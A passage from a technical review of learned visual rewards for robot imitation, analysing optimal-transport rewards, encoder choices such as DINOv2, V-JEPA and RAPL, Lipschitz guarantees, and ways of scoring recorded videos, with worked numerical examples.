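### Image and video models of 2025 and 2026

DINOv2, a successor to DINO, is a popular foundation model for images, meaning a network trained on a very large general collection and reused for many purposes. *Cleanly-DINO* (2026) fits a task-specific model to DINOv2 features and tests it as a policy's input and as a source of reward. When the scene's appearance changed, policies that used raw DINOv2 features lost about twice as much performance as those that used the fitted model's features. As a reward, however, the fitted model did about as well as an older time-contrastive network and *TimeRewarder* (2025), which learns rewards from the distance in time between video frames. The comparison doesn't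 include a transport reward, so it can't show whether DINOv2 would suit one. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) also predicts rewards from vision foundation models.

V-JEPA hides parts of a video, as MVP does with images, but predicts features of the hidden parts rather than their pixels. *EmbodiSwap for Zero-Shot Robot Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that one encoder processes the visible parts, a predictor estimates features for the hidden parts, and a second encoder computes the target features from the whole video. The network can therefore leave out fine detail that it cannot predict, like the weave of a cloth. That should make it a better candidate for transport than MVP. But both papers use these models for other purposes. *EmbodiSwap* uses V-JEPA to build a policy, and *Demo-JEPA* (2026) uses a related model to plan towards a goal. *Demo-JEPA* also needs videos aligned by time or progress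 during training.

*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combines optimal transport with a video model. Its encoder, S3D, was trained on a large collection of videos of everyday activities and turns a whole clip into one vector. A clip encoder can distinguish an opening door from a closing one, while an image encoder gives the half-open door the same embedding in both cases.

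They match clips with clips, not frames with frames, in order to spread a small number of human preferences over many unlabelled clips. Suppose someone prefers clip A to clip B, and the program wants to guess which of two new clips, X and Y, the person would prefer. Each clip has a mass of one half. Suppose the plan moves 0.4 from A to X and from B to Y, and 0.1 from A to Y and from B to X. The evidence for X is

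$$0.4 \times 0.4 - 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.15$$

which is 60% of the highest possible value, 0.25. If the evidence is strong enough, the program treats "X is better than Y" as if a person had said it. A second network then learns a reward from the real and the guessed preferences.

With this method, video encoders generally did better than R3M and CLIP, an image model trained on captioned pictures. Luu and colleagues also changed the lighting, textures and backgrounds of the unlabelled clips in two simulated tasks. The average success rate stayed between 73.6% and 81.6%, compared with 77.6% without the changes. This is encouraging, but the distractions could only affect the guessed preferences, because the policy and the learned reward used the simulator's exact states. This encoder also produces only one vector per clip, so it doesn't provide the frame costs that an ordinary transport reward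 needs.

### Training the encoder on human rankings

None of these losses includes a person's preferences about how the robot should do the task. Tian and colleagues' Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL) trains the encoder on such preferences.

RAPL has a person rank three videos, A, B and C, from best to worst. It assumes that B should be closer to A than C is, and measures closeness by the total transport cost between two videos, written $D(A, B)$ for A and B.

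The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into probabilities, then gives the probability of the person's ranking:

$$\Pr(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{e^{-D(A,B)}}{e^{-D(A,B)} + e^{-D(A,C)}}$$

Training adjusts the encoder to make the observed rankings as probable as possible. (The standard way is to maximise the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. Tian and colleagues call their method maximum likelihood, but their formula adds up the probabilities themselves.)

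For example, suppose the robot in video A pushes two objects into the goal region together. In B it keeps them together but stops halfway, and in C it pushes both into the goal region one at a time. The user ranks the videos in that order. An encoder that only records progress might give $D(A,B) = 0.3$ and $D(A,C) = 0.1$, because A and C end with the same picture. The probability of the user's ranking is then 0.45. If training changes the distances to 0.2 and 0.8, the probability rises to 0.65. To produce the new distances, the encoder has to respond to the gap between the objects, or at least to something in the images that correlates with it.

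The distance must be positive here. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the extended version of the paper, puts a minus sign in front of it that belongs in the reward formula instead. Taken literally, that sign would turn the 0.65 into 0.35, and training would push the better videos apart.

With cosine costs, $D$ is never more than 2, so this model can't give any ranking a probability above about 0.88, even when the ranking is obvious to the person. This limit does little harm to training, because the probability still rises whenever the distances move in the right direction.

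RAPL starts with a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. It replaces the classification layer with a linear layer that turns 512 features into an embedding of 32 numbers, and trains only that layer, which has about 16,000 weights, on 150 rankings. The new layer can strengthen, weaken or combine existing features, but it can't restore information that the earlier layers have lost.

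In Tian and colleagues' simulations, policies trained with RAPL's reward succeeded about 70% of the time, far more often than policies trained with a reward from the same ResNet-18 before tuning. The earlier layers were identical, so ImageNet training must have kept enough information about the objects' positions. Before tuning, that information probably accounted for too little of the distance between embeddings.

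After training, RAPL freezes the encoder and uses it in the ordinary transport reward. In the simulated experiments, a program generated the rankings from the true reward. For trials on a physical robot, Tian and colleagues used 20 human rankings per task. They report that collecting 200 rankings for a single task takes about a day.

RAPL uses people's judgments of which video is better to train an encoder on which videos are similar, although videos of similar quality can show different things. If a robot can pass an obstacle equally well on either side, training will tend to give the two routes similar embeddings, which is fine if the user doesn't care about the route. But a ranking doesn't record why a video is poor. If one video shows a spill, another shows a collision, and the two rank close together, training can give them similar embeddings too, even though they have only their quality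 in common.

### Predicting the reward directly

The more common way to learn from preferences needs no transport or expert video. A network $\hat{r}$ gives each image a score, and the probability that someone prefers video A to video B depends on the total scores:

$$\Pr(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\sum_t \hat{r}(A_t)}}{e^{\sum_t \hat{r}(A_t)} + e^{\sum_t \hat{r}(B_t)}}$$

The robot then uses $\hat{r}$ as its reward. It gets each reward immediately instead of after the rollout ends. It can in principle learn to do better than any demonstration, whereas RAPL's reward is highest when the robot matches the expert.

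The drawback is the number of comparisons required. Luu and colleagues needed roughly 50 to 100 comparisons to match the true reward's performance in simulated locomotion, and about 1,000 in simulated manipulation, even though their reward network used exact states instead of images. The network has to learn a score for every situation the robot might reach. With RAPL, the expert video already shows what to aim for, and the encoder only has to learn from the rankings which differences matter.

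Tian and colleagues gave RAPL and a direct predictor the same 150 rankings and tuned only the last layer of each. The direct predictor was competitive in a simple two-dimensional world but failed with a simulated arm. Maps of the image regions that contributed most to the embedding suggest that it failed because it relied heavily on the arm and the background, while RAPL relied more on the objects and the goal region. With 300 rankings, the predictor's map shifted somewhat towards the objects. The maps are only suggestive because they average over all the numbers in the embedding, which lets positive and negative contributions cancel.

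Some of RAPL's advantage over the direct predictor may come from the ten expert videos used in its reward. The direct predictor, as described in the paper, used only the rankings.

### Who should decide what is relevant

Tian and colleagues argue that relevance depends on what the user wants, so the user should have input into training the encoder. Hu and colleagues' results are the best argument for training without that input. Their joint-embedding encoders gave useful transport rewards with one demonstration per task, although the encoders had not been trained on any images from the simulators. It is easy to try one of these encoders on a new task. But whoever designs the training still makes decisions about what is relevant. For example, randomly changing the colours of training photographs teaches an encoder to ignore colour, which is a problem if the user wants the robot to stack plates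 by colour.

The best case for action labels comes from Haldar and colleagues' work on FISH. With an encoder trained by behavior cloning, the robot flipped a bagel in nine of ten trials and picked up a dollar bill in eight of ten. It did much worse with encoders trained on large general datasets: three flips and no pickups with MVP, no flips and one pickup with R3M, and no successes on either task with an ImageNet encoder. A small amount of data from the task's own scene seems to have helped more than much larger datasets from elsewhere.

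However, changing the encoder also changed the policy's input, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. The dollar-bill result has another problem that the bagel result doesn't. Haldar and colleagues say the comparison used a starting policy that looks up similar frames in the demonstration. Elsewhere they report that a robot trained from this policy never picked up the bill, even with the cloned encoder, and that the eight successes came from training with a different starting policy, which replays the expert's actions. If the other encoders used the first policy, the comparison changed the starting policy as well as the encoder.

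Human rankings make most sense when a task can succeed in several ways and the user likes only some of them. Successful demonstrations and the expert's actions alone don't reveal which of the demonstrations' shared features the user cares about. If only the goal matters, rankings may add little. When Tian and colleagues dropped the preference for keeping objects together from a simple pushing task, RAPL with 150 rankings and temporal cycle consistency with 500 demonstrations reached similar final success rates. Most of their evidence for rankings comes from a simulated user who always ranks by the true reward, and real users will be less consistent.

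*Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (2025) argues that when steps must happen in a particular order, the reward depends on the whole rollout, and no distance between individual frames can capture it. Changing the training loss cannot fix this for an encoder that processes one image at a time, because the transport plan ignores the order of the frames.

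## What can be proved, and what irrelevant features do to the costs

A low transport cost means that the encoder's embeddings of the rollout are similar to those of the expert video, but the user wants a robot that does the task about as well as the expert. Under one condition, a low cost implies that it does, and the proof takes a few lines.

### From a low cost to a good rollout

The condition is that the true reward is a Lipschitz function of the embedding. This means that some function $g$ gives a frame's true reward from its embedding alone, and that some number $L$ satisfies

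$$|g(x) - g(y)| \le L \lVert x - y \rVert$$

for any two embeddings $x$ and $y$. A small change in the embedding then brings only a small change in reward. For example, take the pushing task with the reward $-\max(d_1, d_2) - \lVert p_1 - p_2 \rVert$, and imagine an encoder that outputs the two objects' positions in metres. Moving one object by a centimetre changes the farther distance by at most a centimetre and the gap by at most a centimetre. The worst case is slightly higher if both objects move, and $L = 1 + \sqrt{2}$, or about 2.4, covers every case.

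Now take a rollout with embeddings $z_t$, an expert video with embeddings $e_j$, and any transport plan $P$. Each rollout frame sends out a mass of $1/T$ and each expert frame receives $1/M$, so both average rewards are sums over the same table:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_j g(e_j) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t g(z_t) = \sum_{t,j} P_{tj}\,\bigl[g(e_j) - g(z_t)\bigr]$$

By the Lipschitz condition, each bracket is at most $L \lVert e_j - z_t \rVert$. The gap is therefore at most $L$ times the total distance that the plan moves the mass. This holds for every plan that obeys the mass rules, including the cheapest one, whose total distance is the Wasserstein-1 distance $W_1$:

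$$\text{gap in average true reward} \le L\, W_1$$

Swapping the expert and the robot gives the same limit in the other direction, so a robot that stays close to the expert can't do much better than the expert either.

This is the easy half of Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, which Zhu and colleagues use to explain adversarial methods. The harder half is that the bound can't be improved without knowing more about the reward, because some function with the constant $L$ has a gap of exactly $L\,W_1$. Xiao and colleagues show that the largest gap depends on the kind of reward one assumes. If the reward can be any function between −1 and 1, the total variation distance gives the largest gap instead. That distance shares a flaw with the Kullback–Leibler divergence: it ignores how far apart the frames are.

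The bound for cosine cost needs one more step. Between embeddings of length one, the distance is $\sqrt{2C_{tj}}$, and an average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average. If $C$ is the total cosine transport cost, then

$$\text{gap} \le L \sum_{t,j} P_{tj}\sqrt{2C_{tj}} \le L\sqrt{2C}$$

In the earlier three-frame example, suppose the true reward is the second number of the embedding: 0 at the start, 0.6 partway and 1 at the goal. Then $L = 1$. The expert averages 0.533 and the robot that stalls averages 0.333, a gap of 0.2. The Wasserstein bound on this gap is 0.211, which is nearly exact, and the cosine bound is 0.365. Because of the square root, halving the cosine bound requires cutting the cost to a quarter.

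A blurred plan from the Sinkhorn algorithm still satisfies the mass constraints, so its transport cost also gives a valid but looser bound. Chang and colleagues call the Sinkhorn distance an upper bound on $W_1$ when the entropy weight is small, which is true of the blurred plan's transport cost. But the quantity the algorithm minimises also subtracts the entropy and can fall below zero, so it can't replace the transport cost in the bound.

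Robots usually learn to maximise a discounted total, not an average. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that the gap in this total is at most $L\,W_1/(1-\gamma)$, and *How does Your RL Agent Explore?* (2024) derives a bound of the same form for any two policies. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is 100. The distance in these bounds compares how often two policies visit each state and take each action, with less weight on later moments. A transport reward weights all frames equally and leaves out the actions, so these bounds don't apply to it directly.

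### Rewards that jump

Some rewards have no finite $L$ even if the encoder is perfect. In a two-dimensional task from Tian and colleagues, a simulated robot pushes an object to a goal while keeping it out of an off-limits zone. The true reward is minus the object's distance from the goal, with a further 2 subtracted whenever the object is too close to the zone. Two positions of the object a millimetre apart, on either side of that limit, can therefore differ in reward by 2.

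A guarantee is still possible if the expert's object always stays at least 10 cm beyond the limit. A ramp that falls by 2 over those 10 cm can then replace the jump. The ramp reward equals the true reward for the expert and never exceeds it for the robot, so a bound on how far the robot falls short of the expert under the ramp also holds for the true reward. However, $L$ is about 21 if the embedding gives the object's position in metres, so the robot has to follow the expert very closely before the bound is useful.

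The proof also assumes that each frame has its own reward, so it doesn't cover rewards that depend on history. However, *Multi-Task Imitation Learning for Linear Dynamical Systems* (2022) applies the same duality to whole trajectories.

### Features that the encoder drops

Suppose an encoder for the pushing task outputs only the objects' distances from the goal, $d_1$ and $d_2$. In two scenes, both objects are 40 cm from the goal, but they are 5 cm apart in the first and 80 cm apart, on opposite sides of the goal, in the second. Both scenes have the embedding (0.4, 0.4), but their true rewards are −0.45 and −1.20. No function of the embedding can return both values, so $g$ doesn't exist and the bound doesn't apply. A robot could push the objects to the goal from opposite sides, match the expert's embeddings exactly, and still do what the user dislikes.

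A weaker bound survives if some Lipschitz function predicts the true reward of every frame to within an error $\eta$. The error can enter once for the expert and once for the robot, so

$$\text{gap} \le L\,W_1 + 2\eta$$

In the example, a single value has to represent two rewards that differ by 0.75, so $\eta$ is at least 0.375. Practice lowers only the first term of the bound, so the bound can never fall below 0.75.

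An encoder that nearly drops a feature causes a milder version of the problem. If the embedding moves by only 0.01 while the true reward rises by 1, $L$ has to be at least 100. The guarantee still holds, but it is too weak to be useful unless the transport cost is tiny.

A feature can also be present in some settings and absent in others. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes missing features from features that exist but don't generalise. For instance, an encoder might capture the gap between two objects in the lab but not on a darker table. The robot has to be taught a missing feature, but it needs more varied training data for one that doesn't generalise. A robot that confuses the two cases will keep adding features, which can lead to spurious correlations.

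### Features that the encoder should have dropped

The bound still holds when the embedding includes irrelevant features. Suppose it also records the colour of the tablecloth. $g$ need not depend on that number, so $L$ can stay the same, but the colour still counts towards $W_1$. If the robot's tablecloth differs from the expert's, $W_1$ stays well above zero however well the robot does the task, and the bound may then allow almost any gap.

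The effect on learning is more serious, because the robot maximises the transport reward rather than the true one. If the robot can't change the tablecloth, the mismatch adds about the same transport cost to every rollout and may do little harm. If its behaviour does affect the irrelevant feature, the robot may do the task worse to look more like the expert.

Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, turn the two requirements on an encoder, to keep what matters and drop the rest, into a formula. They score a robot's representation $\phi_R$ against the person's, $\phi_H$, by

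$$-\min_F \sum_s \lVert F^\top \phi_R(s) - \phi_H(s) \rVert^2 - \lambda \dim(\phi_R)$$

The first term is low if no linear map $F$ can recover the person's features from the robot's, so it penalises dropped features. The second term penalises the number of dimensions to discourage irrelevant ones.

This score suits methods that learn a reward or a policy from the representation, but it could mislead someone choosing an encoder for a transport reward. The map $F$ can amplify a weak feature or set a strong one to zero, and a transport reward does neither. The penalty is also the same for any extra dimension, whether that dimension barely varies or accounts for most of the distance between frames.

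Probes of real encoders have a similar limitation, because a precise estimate of a scene's state doesn't show that the features used for it dominate the distances. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) estimated the states of a robot arm and nearby objects from different encoders' features. The estimates were more precise with V-JEPA 2, a newer version of the V-JEPA video model, than with DINOv2 or SigLIP, a model trained on images and text. The paper's explanation is that DINOv2 tends to preserve detail from the whole image, while SigLIP may overlook objects seldom mentioned in text. That would make irrelevant features the main risk with DINOv2 and dropped features the main risk with SigLIP.

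Even learned weights don't always solve the problem of irrelevant features. *The Temporal Trap* (2025) reports that policies using pre-trained features tend to overfit to dominant but irrelevant parts of the scene, such as the background.

Removing irrelevant features also carries a risk. As with colour, removing the background from training images can confuse a robot whose user cares about a background cue (*CIVIL*, 2025). A change that makes the reward more reliable for one user can therefore invalidate the guarantee for another.

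The three examples below use made-up numbers. The first two use the earlier three-frame video, in which the task part of each embedding has length one. They assume that the background adds one independent number, its strength, to the embedding and leaves the others unchanged. The third uses separate numbers for the arm and the object.

### Illustration 1: the same background in both videos

In the earlier masked-autoencoder example, an extra coordinate of 10 in every embedding was enough to blur the Sinkhorn plan. A much smaller number can do the same. Suppose that both videos show the same patterned wall, which adds the number 3 to every embedding. If two frames have task parts $x$ and $y$, their new cosine cost is

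$$1 - \frac{x \cdot y + 9}{1 + 9} = \frac{1 - x \cdot y}{10}$$

Every cost falls to a tenth of its old value, but the guarantee doesn't change. Distances between the rescaled embeddings shrink by a factor of $\sqrt{10}$, so $L$ grows by the same factor, which exactly offsets the lower cost in $L\sqrt{2C}$.

Dividing every cost by 10 has the same effect on the Sinkhorn plan as multiplying $\varepsilon$ by 10, so a weight of 0.1 now blurs the plan as much as a weight of 1 did before. The total rewards with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ are:

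| Strength of the shared background | Costs divided by | Exact copy | Stays partway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.020 | −0.200 |
| 2 | 5 | −0.033 | −0.040 |
| 3 | 10 | −0.025 | −0.020 |

At strength 2, copying the expert still earns slightly more than staying partway, but at strength 3 it earns less. Multiplying the finished rewards by 10 wouldn't help, because the plan is already blurred. The entropy weight has to shrink along with the costs. Tian and colleagues observed diffuse plans with real encoders, where scale may not be the only cause.

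### Illustration 2: a background in the rollout only

Now suppose that only the robot's videos contain the wall, with a strength of 1. Each rollout embedding has length $\sqrt{2}$, and the expert's embeddings have a zero in the extra position. A pair of frames that used to cost $C_{tj}$ now costs

$$1 - \frac{1 - C_{tj}}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.29 + 0.71\,C_{tj}$$

A perfect copy of the expert therefore has a cost of 0.29 instead of 0. Every plan moves the same total mass, so the 0.29 is the same for all of them, and multiplying the rest by 0.71 doesn't change which plan has the lowest cost unless the objective includes an entropy term. In that case, the optimal plan becomes a little more blurred, as if $\varepsilon$ were 1.4 times larger.

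The differences between rollouts also shrink modestly, but the rollouts keep their order. The cost of stalling for a frame was 0.067 higher than that of a perfect copy, and is now 0.047 higher. The guarantee weakens more. A perfect copy now has a cost of 0.29, which makes $L\sqrt{2C}$ about $0.77L$, even though its actual gap is zero.

This relatively harmless result depends on the background being constant. Suppose instead that the arm hides the wall only when it is partway through the task. Copying the expert now costs 0.195, because the wall is visible in two frames out of three, while staying partway costs 0.200, because the wall is never visible, so finishing the task barely increases the reward. If the wall has a strength of 2, copying costs 0.37 and staying partway still costs 0.20, so the robot gets a higher reward by staying partway.

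### Illustration 3: the arm against the object

As a last example, suppose part of the embedding describes the arm and part describes an object that the user wants moved. Pairing the frames in order and using squared Euclidean distance keeps the arithmetic simple, because the errors for the two parts add. In rollout A, the arm copies the expert's movements perfectly but misses the object, which stays where it is. The average squared error is 0.5 for the object and 0 for the arm. In rollout B, the arm takes a different path but moves the object exactly as the expert did. The average squared error is 0.3 for the arm and 0 for the object.

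If the squared distance gives arm features a weight of $w_a$ and object features a weight of $w_o$, the costs are

$$\text{A: } 0.5\,w_o \qquad \text{B: } 0.3\,w_a$$

A has the lower cost, and so the higher reward, whenever $w_a$ is more than 5/3 times $w_o$. Weights on squared distances are the squares of the features' scales, so the arm's features only have to be scaled about 30% larger than the object's. An encoder could also reach the threshold by repeating information. If it records the arm's position in six numbers and the object's in three, all on the same scale, the arm has twice the weight, and the robot learns to move its arm correctly without touching the object.

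The guarantee doesn't prevent this. With $w_a = 2$ and $w_o = 1$, the average squared distance is 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, so A's true reward is within $0.71L$ of the expert's and B's is within $0.77L$. Both bounds are correct, but A's is tighter even though B has done the whole task.

Whether B is better depends on what the user wants. Someone who wants the arm to stay clear of an espresso machine cares about the arm's path. But a robot whose body differs from the expert's may be unable to follow the expert's path.

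### Where real encoders differ

Real encoders mix information about the background and the objects in the same numbers. Many produce a single vector for the whole image, which *Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (2026) calls a global feature. The ResNet-18 that Tian and colleagues use averages the features from all positions in the image in one of its last steps, so the wall and the object both contribute to each average.

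The rule from the first illustration no longer holds if the wall adds 3 to the second number of each embedding, which already records progress towards the goal. The embeddings become (1, 3), (0.8, 3.6) and (0, 4). The cosine cost between the start and partway frames falls by a factor of about 38, while the cost between the partway and goal frames falls by a factor of about 17. The cost of stalling for a frame drops from a sixth of the cost of never moving to less than a tenth. No choice of $\varepsilon$ can undo this, because the costs have changed relative to one another.

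Plain Euclidean distance would avoid this problem, since adding the same vector to both embeddings leaves their difference unchanged. It is therefore worth trying when both videos have the same background. But the advantage disappears if the program first rescales the embeddings to length one. The advantage also depends on the background adding the same vector to every frame's embedding, which is unlikely in a real network. The layers before the average are nonlinear, so the effect of the background can depend on what is in front of it. An arm also hides different parts of the background as it moves, and a change of lighting can affect the background, the arm and the object together.

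A real encoder does not give the arm or the object a single fixed weight. It may be very sensitive to the object's position in the middle of the table and hardly sensitive to it near the edge, so a robot could be rewarded for the right behaviour in one place and the wrong behaviour in another. The constant $L$ has to hold even in the least sensitive region that matters.

*Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* also covers encoders that divide a scene into separate vectors, called slots, for individual objects. Slots come closer to the independence that the illustrations assume, and in principle a user could give the background slot no weight. A transport reward would then need a rule for pairing slots between images to compute a frame cost.

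## Scoring recorded videos without training a policy

Training a policy is a slow way to test a reward, and if the robot fails, the learning algorithm may be at fault rather than the reward. A quicker test is to compute the reward for recorded videos of behaviour whose quality is already known, then check whether better behaviour gets a higher reward.

Tian and colleagues ran a test of this kind in 2023 on 100 simulated videos. The simulator supplies the true reward at every moment, so each video has two curves over time, one for the true reward and one for the reward computed from images. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well they agree. Rank the $n$ moments of a video by each reward, and let $d_i$ be the difference between the two ranks of moment $i$. If there are no ties,

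$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 if both rewards put the moments in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

In the earlier pushing task, for example, suppose the two objects start 40 cm from the goal and 5 cm apart. If the arm delivers them one at a time, the true reward goes from −0.45 to −0.80 and then to about 0. A reward that measures only progress, such as minus the sum of the objects' distances to the goal, goes from −0.8 to −0.4 to 0. The true rewards rank 2, 1, 3 and the progress rewards rank 1, 2, 3, so the rank correlation is 0.5.

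### RAPL and the alternatives

The videos show a simulated Franka arm on two tasks. In Grouping, the usual task, the arm pushes two objects to the goal together. Clutter has two rectangular blocks and four cubes, coloured red, green or the same blue as the goal region. The user wants the rectangular blocks pushed together, and the true reward also subtracts a tenth of the total distance the cubes have moved.

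| Reward | Grouping | Clutter |
|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Direct reward prediction | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| MVP tuned on images of the task, with transport | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| R3M with transport | 0.03 | −0.17 |
| ImageNet with transport | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| MVP with transport | −0.10 | 0.08 |

RAPL and the ImageNet encoder use the same ResNet-18 and the same kind of reward, so tuning on 150 rankings probably accounts for most of the difference between them. But those rankings came from a simulated rater who used the same reward that the correlation is measured against, and the other transport encoders had no rankings. The table shows that 150 rankings can make the distances between embeddings reflect much of a known reward, but not how well RAPL would agree with a real person.

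Direct prediction is the fairer comparison for RAPL because it learned from the same rankings. RAPL's correlation is higher by 0.21 on grouping and 0.35 on clutter, although RAPL also used an expert video for comparison. Tuning MVP without rankings gives some idea of how much exposure to the scene helps by itself. It raised MVP's correlation by 0.29 on grouping but only 0.03 on clutter.

The smaller differences in the table may not mean much, since Tian and colleagues give averages without a measure of spread. They also don't say whether the 100 videos were separate from the training videos. Their 2024 extension repeats the same figures, so it doesn't count as a second measurement.

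The table omits temporal cycle consistency, which might have scored quite well. In the example above, the progress-only reward had a correlation of 0.5 on the video the user dislikes. If the arm pushes the objects together instead, the correlation is 1, for an average of 0.75. Yet if the three progress rewards are the same in both videos, their totals are also the same, so the reward doesn't favour the behaviour the user wants. Tian and colleagues' plots show a similar problem in a simpler two-dimensional world, where the temporal-cycle reward is just closeness to a goal image.

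### Comparing moments or comparing videos

A transport reward can also score badly on this test while working as intended. In the earlier three-frame example, the true reward is 0 at the start, 0.6 partway and 1 at the goal. If the robot copies the expert perfectly, the exact transport plan gives every frame a reward of 0, so the frames can't be ranked. With an entropy weight of 0.5, the rewards are −0.050, −0.054 and −0.060. They fall as the true reward rises, so the rank correlation is −1.

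The robot that stalls for a frame and then reaches the goal gets rewards of −0.069, −0.069 and −0.044, which give a correlation of 1. By this test, the reward is perfect on the stalled rollout and as bad as possible on the copy, even though the copy is the better rollout. The total rewards rank the two rollouts correctly, at −0.165 for the copy and −0.183 for the stall.

The near-zero correlations for R3M and ImageNet are therefore weaker evidence against those encoders than they look. RAPL's reward rises during the preferred videos that Tian and colleagues plot, but the transport formula doesn't require this. It possibly rises because the objects start in different places across videos and finish in the same region, so the frame costs are lower towards the end. A more useful test would compute one total per video and correlate the totals across the 100 videos.

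Even a good correlation across videos wouldn't guarantee a good policy. A learner looks for behaviour with a high reward, and may find some that no recorded video contains. A single awkward pose that wrongly gets a high reward could ruin training. On grouping, the direct predictor's correlation of 0.38 was well above that of the untuned encoders, but the policies trained on it succeeded at most about 10% of the time, much like those trained on the untuned encoders.

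### Transport plans and attention maps

Tian and colleagues also plot the transport plans between an expert video and two others, one preferred and one disliked. With RAPL, the plan for the preferred video has a sharp diagonal because early frames match early frames and late frames match late ones, even though the formula ignores order. The plan for the disliked video is nearly even. With MVP and temporal cycle consistency, the plans are diffuse for both videos, so neither encoder separates the stages clearly even when the robot does what the user wants. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that a masked autoencoder made almost all frames look alike.

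The plots cover only a few videos. They also show transport plans, which depend only on relative costs. Adding 0.5 to every frame cost would lower the total reward by 0.5 but leave the plan unchanged, so we can't tell from an even plan whether the disliked video was close to the expert's or far from it. As in the earlier illustration, the plan may also be even because the entropy weight is too large. Plots of the costs would help settle both questions.

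The attention maps mentioned earlier come from the encoder's last two steps. ResNet-18 computes a list of features $F_i$ at each of $N$ positions and averages them, and a final layer with weights $W$ turns the average into the embedding $z$. Ignoring any constant offset,

$$z = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} W F_i$$

so $WF_i/N$ is the contribution of position $i$. Tian and colleagues average the 32 numbers in $WF_i$ to get the brightness of that position. By this measure RAPL relied more on the objects and the goal region, and direct prediction more on the arm and the background. The arm stayed bright in the direct predictor's maps even with 300 rankings.

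Tian and colleagues suggest that direct prediction picked up spurious correlations from these irrelevant areas, which is plausible, but the maps don't establish it. A wall that contributes the same large vector to every frame would be bright in the maps, yet it might only shift all the predicted rewards equally, leaving their order unchanged. Each position's features also depend on the surrounding pixels, so a bright patch on the arm may partly reflect an object next to it. One could test for cause by editing the images, for example by moving the arm while leaving the objects in place, and checking whether the reward changes.

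### Sorting whole rollouts

In the 2023 FISH paper, Haldar and colleagues compute the transport reward for several whole rollouts on physical robots, using one demonstration of the task, and show the rollouts in a figure in order of reward. They use the figure to argue that their behaviour-cloned encoder is good enough for computing rewards, even though the cloned policy typically reaches the object and then makes small errors that keep it from finishing the task.

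This is closer to what a learner needs than a correlation within each video, but the only evidence is a picture of rollouts sorted by score. Any score would produce a sorted row, so readers have to judge by eye whether the rollouts improve from left to right. Haldar and colleagues don't report a correlation between the scores and independent grades.

In their 2024 extension, Tian and colleagues came close to properly checking RAPL against real people's judgments. They trained RAPL on 20 human rankings per task and used it to produce 200 more rankings from recorded robot rollouts. They report how well the policies trained on those rankings behaved, but not how often RAPL's rankings agreed with the person's.

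### Guessing which clip a person would prefer

Luu and colleagues also use transport to judge recordings. Their method, Video-based Optimal Transport Preference (ICML 2026), matches whole clips and copies a few human preferences to unlabelled pairs. In simulation, they use 10 labelled pairs, plus 10,000 unlabelled pairs for locomotion and 50,000 for manipulation. The 10 labels mostly come from the true reward, as in Tian and colleagues' experiments.

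We can get some idea of how good the guesses are by comparing the policies that result from them with policies trained on true labels:

| Labels used to learn the reward | Locomotion score | Manipulation success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 true labels only | 65.3 | 31.0% |
| 10 true labels plus guesses | 92.8 | 67.6% |
| True labels for the unlabelled pairs too | 92.4 | 80.1% |

The guessed labels were as useful as true labels for locomotion, but not for manipulation. Wrong guesses may explain the gap, but so may having fewer labels to learn from, since the method discards guesses with weak evidence. Raising the threshold for keeping a guess generally helped, though on one hopping task it eventually left too few labels. Optimal transport also did better overall than simpler rules, such as copying the label of the most similar labelled pair.

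Luu and colleagues also score recordings directly. On a simulated door-opening task, the reward learned with guessed preferences correlated more strongly with the true reward than the one learned from 10 labels alone. In a recording of a real arm failing to lift a banana, the reward learned from just five human preferences was wrongly high during part of the failure. Adding guesses for 2,000 more pairs corrected this. The policies also improved, from 5 to 8 successes in 10 trials with the banana and from 5 to 7 with a drawer, although 10 trials are too few to measure the size of the gain reliably.

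The small effect of visual distractors, mentioned earlier, may owe something to transport as well as to the encoder. Suppose new lighting adds the same vector $b$ to the embedding $y$ of every unlabelled clip. If the cost is squared Euclidean distance, the cost of matching $y$ to a labelled clip $x$ becomes

$$\lVert x - y - b \rVert^2 = \lVert x - y \rVert^2 - 2b \cdot x + 2b \cdot y + \lVert b \rVert^2$$

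Each extra term depends on at most one of the two clips, and every clip has a fixed mass, so the extra terms add the same total to every plan. The best plan therefore doesn't change, however large $b$ is. This holds only roughly for ordinary Euclidean distance, which Luu and colleagues use. The argument also doesn't explain their results with moving video backgrounds, which can affect each clip differently. Average success fell by only 3 to 4 percentage points with those backgrounds, so the encoder is probably fairly robust too.

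### Detecting failures during a rollout

*ARMADA* (Yu, Lv et al., 2025) uses optimal transport to decide when a robot needs human help. The system runs several robots at once, and its detector, FLOAT, calls an operator when a rollout seems to be failing. FLOAT uses the policy's own encoder, a DINOv2 network trained further on 50 demonstrations of the task. During a rollout, it computes the transport cost between the frames so far and each demonstration, and raises an alarm if the lowest cost exceeds a threshold. The threshold starts at the 90th percentile of the costs of successful rollouts.

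The formula in the paper compares an unfinished rollout with complete demonstrations, which should cause false alarms at the start. In the three-frame example, a robot that has just begun has a cost of 0.4, the same as one that never moves. The working system may compare the rollout with only the corresponding part of each demonstration, but the paper doesn't mention this.

Yu and colleagues tested FLOAT on four physical tasks: pouring marbles, hanging up a mug, putting a mango in a drawer and folding a towel. They define accuracy as the average of two rates, the share of failures that trigger an alarm and the share of successes that don't. FLOAT's accuracy averaged nearly 95%, more than 20% better than the strongest earlier method, which looks for inconsistencies between the robot's successive action plans. Combining the two methods performed about as well as FLOAT alone.

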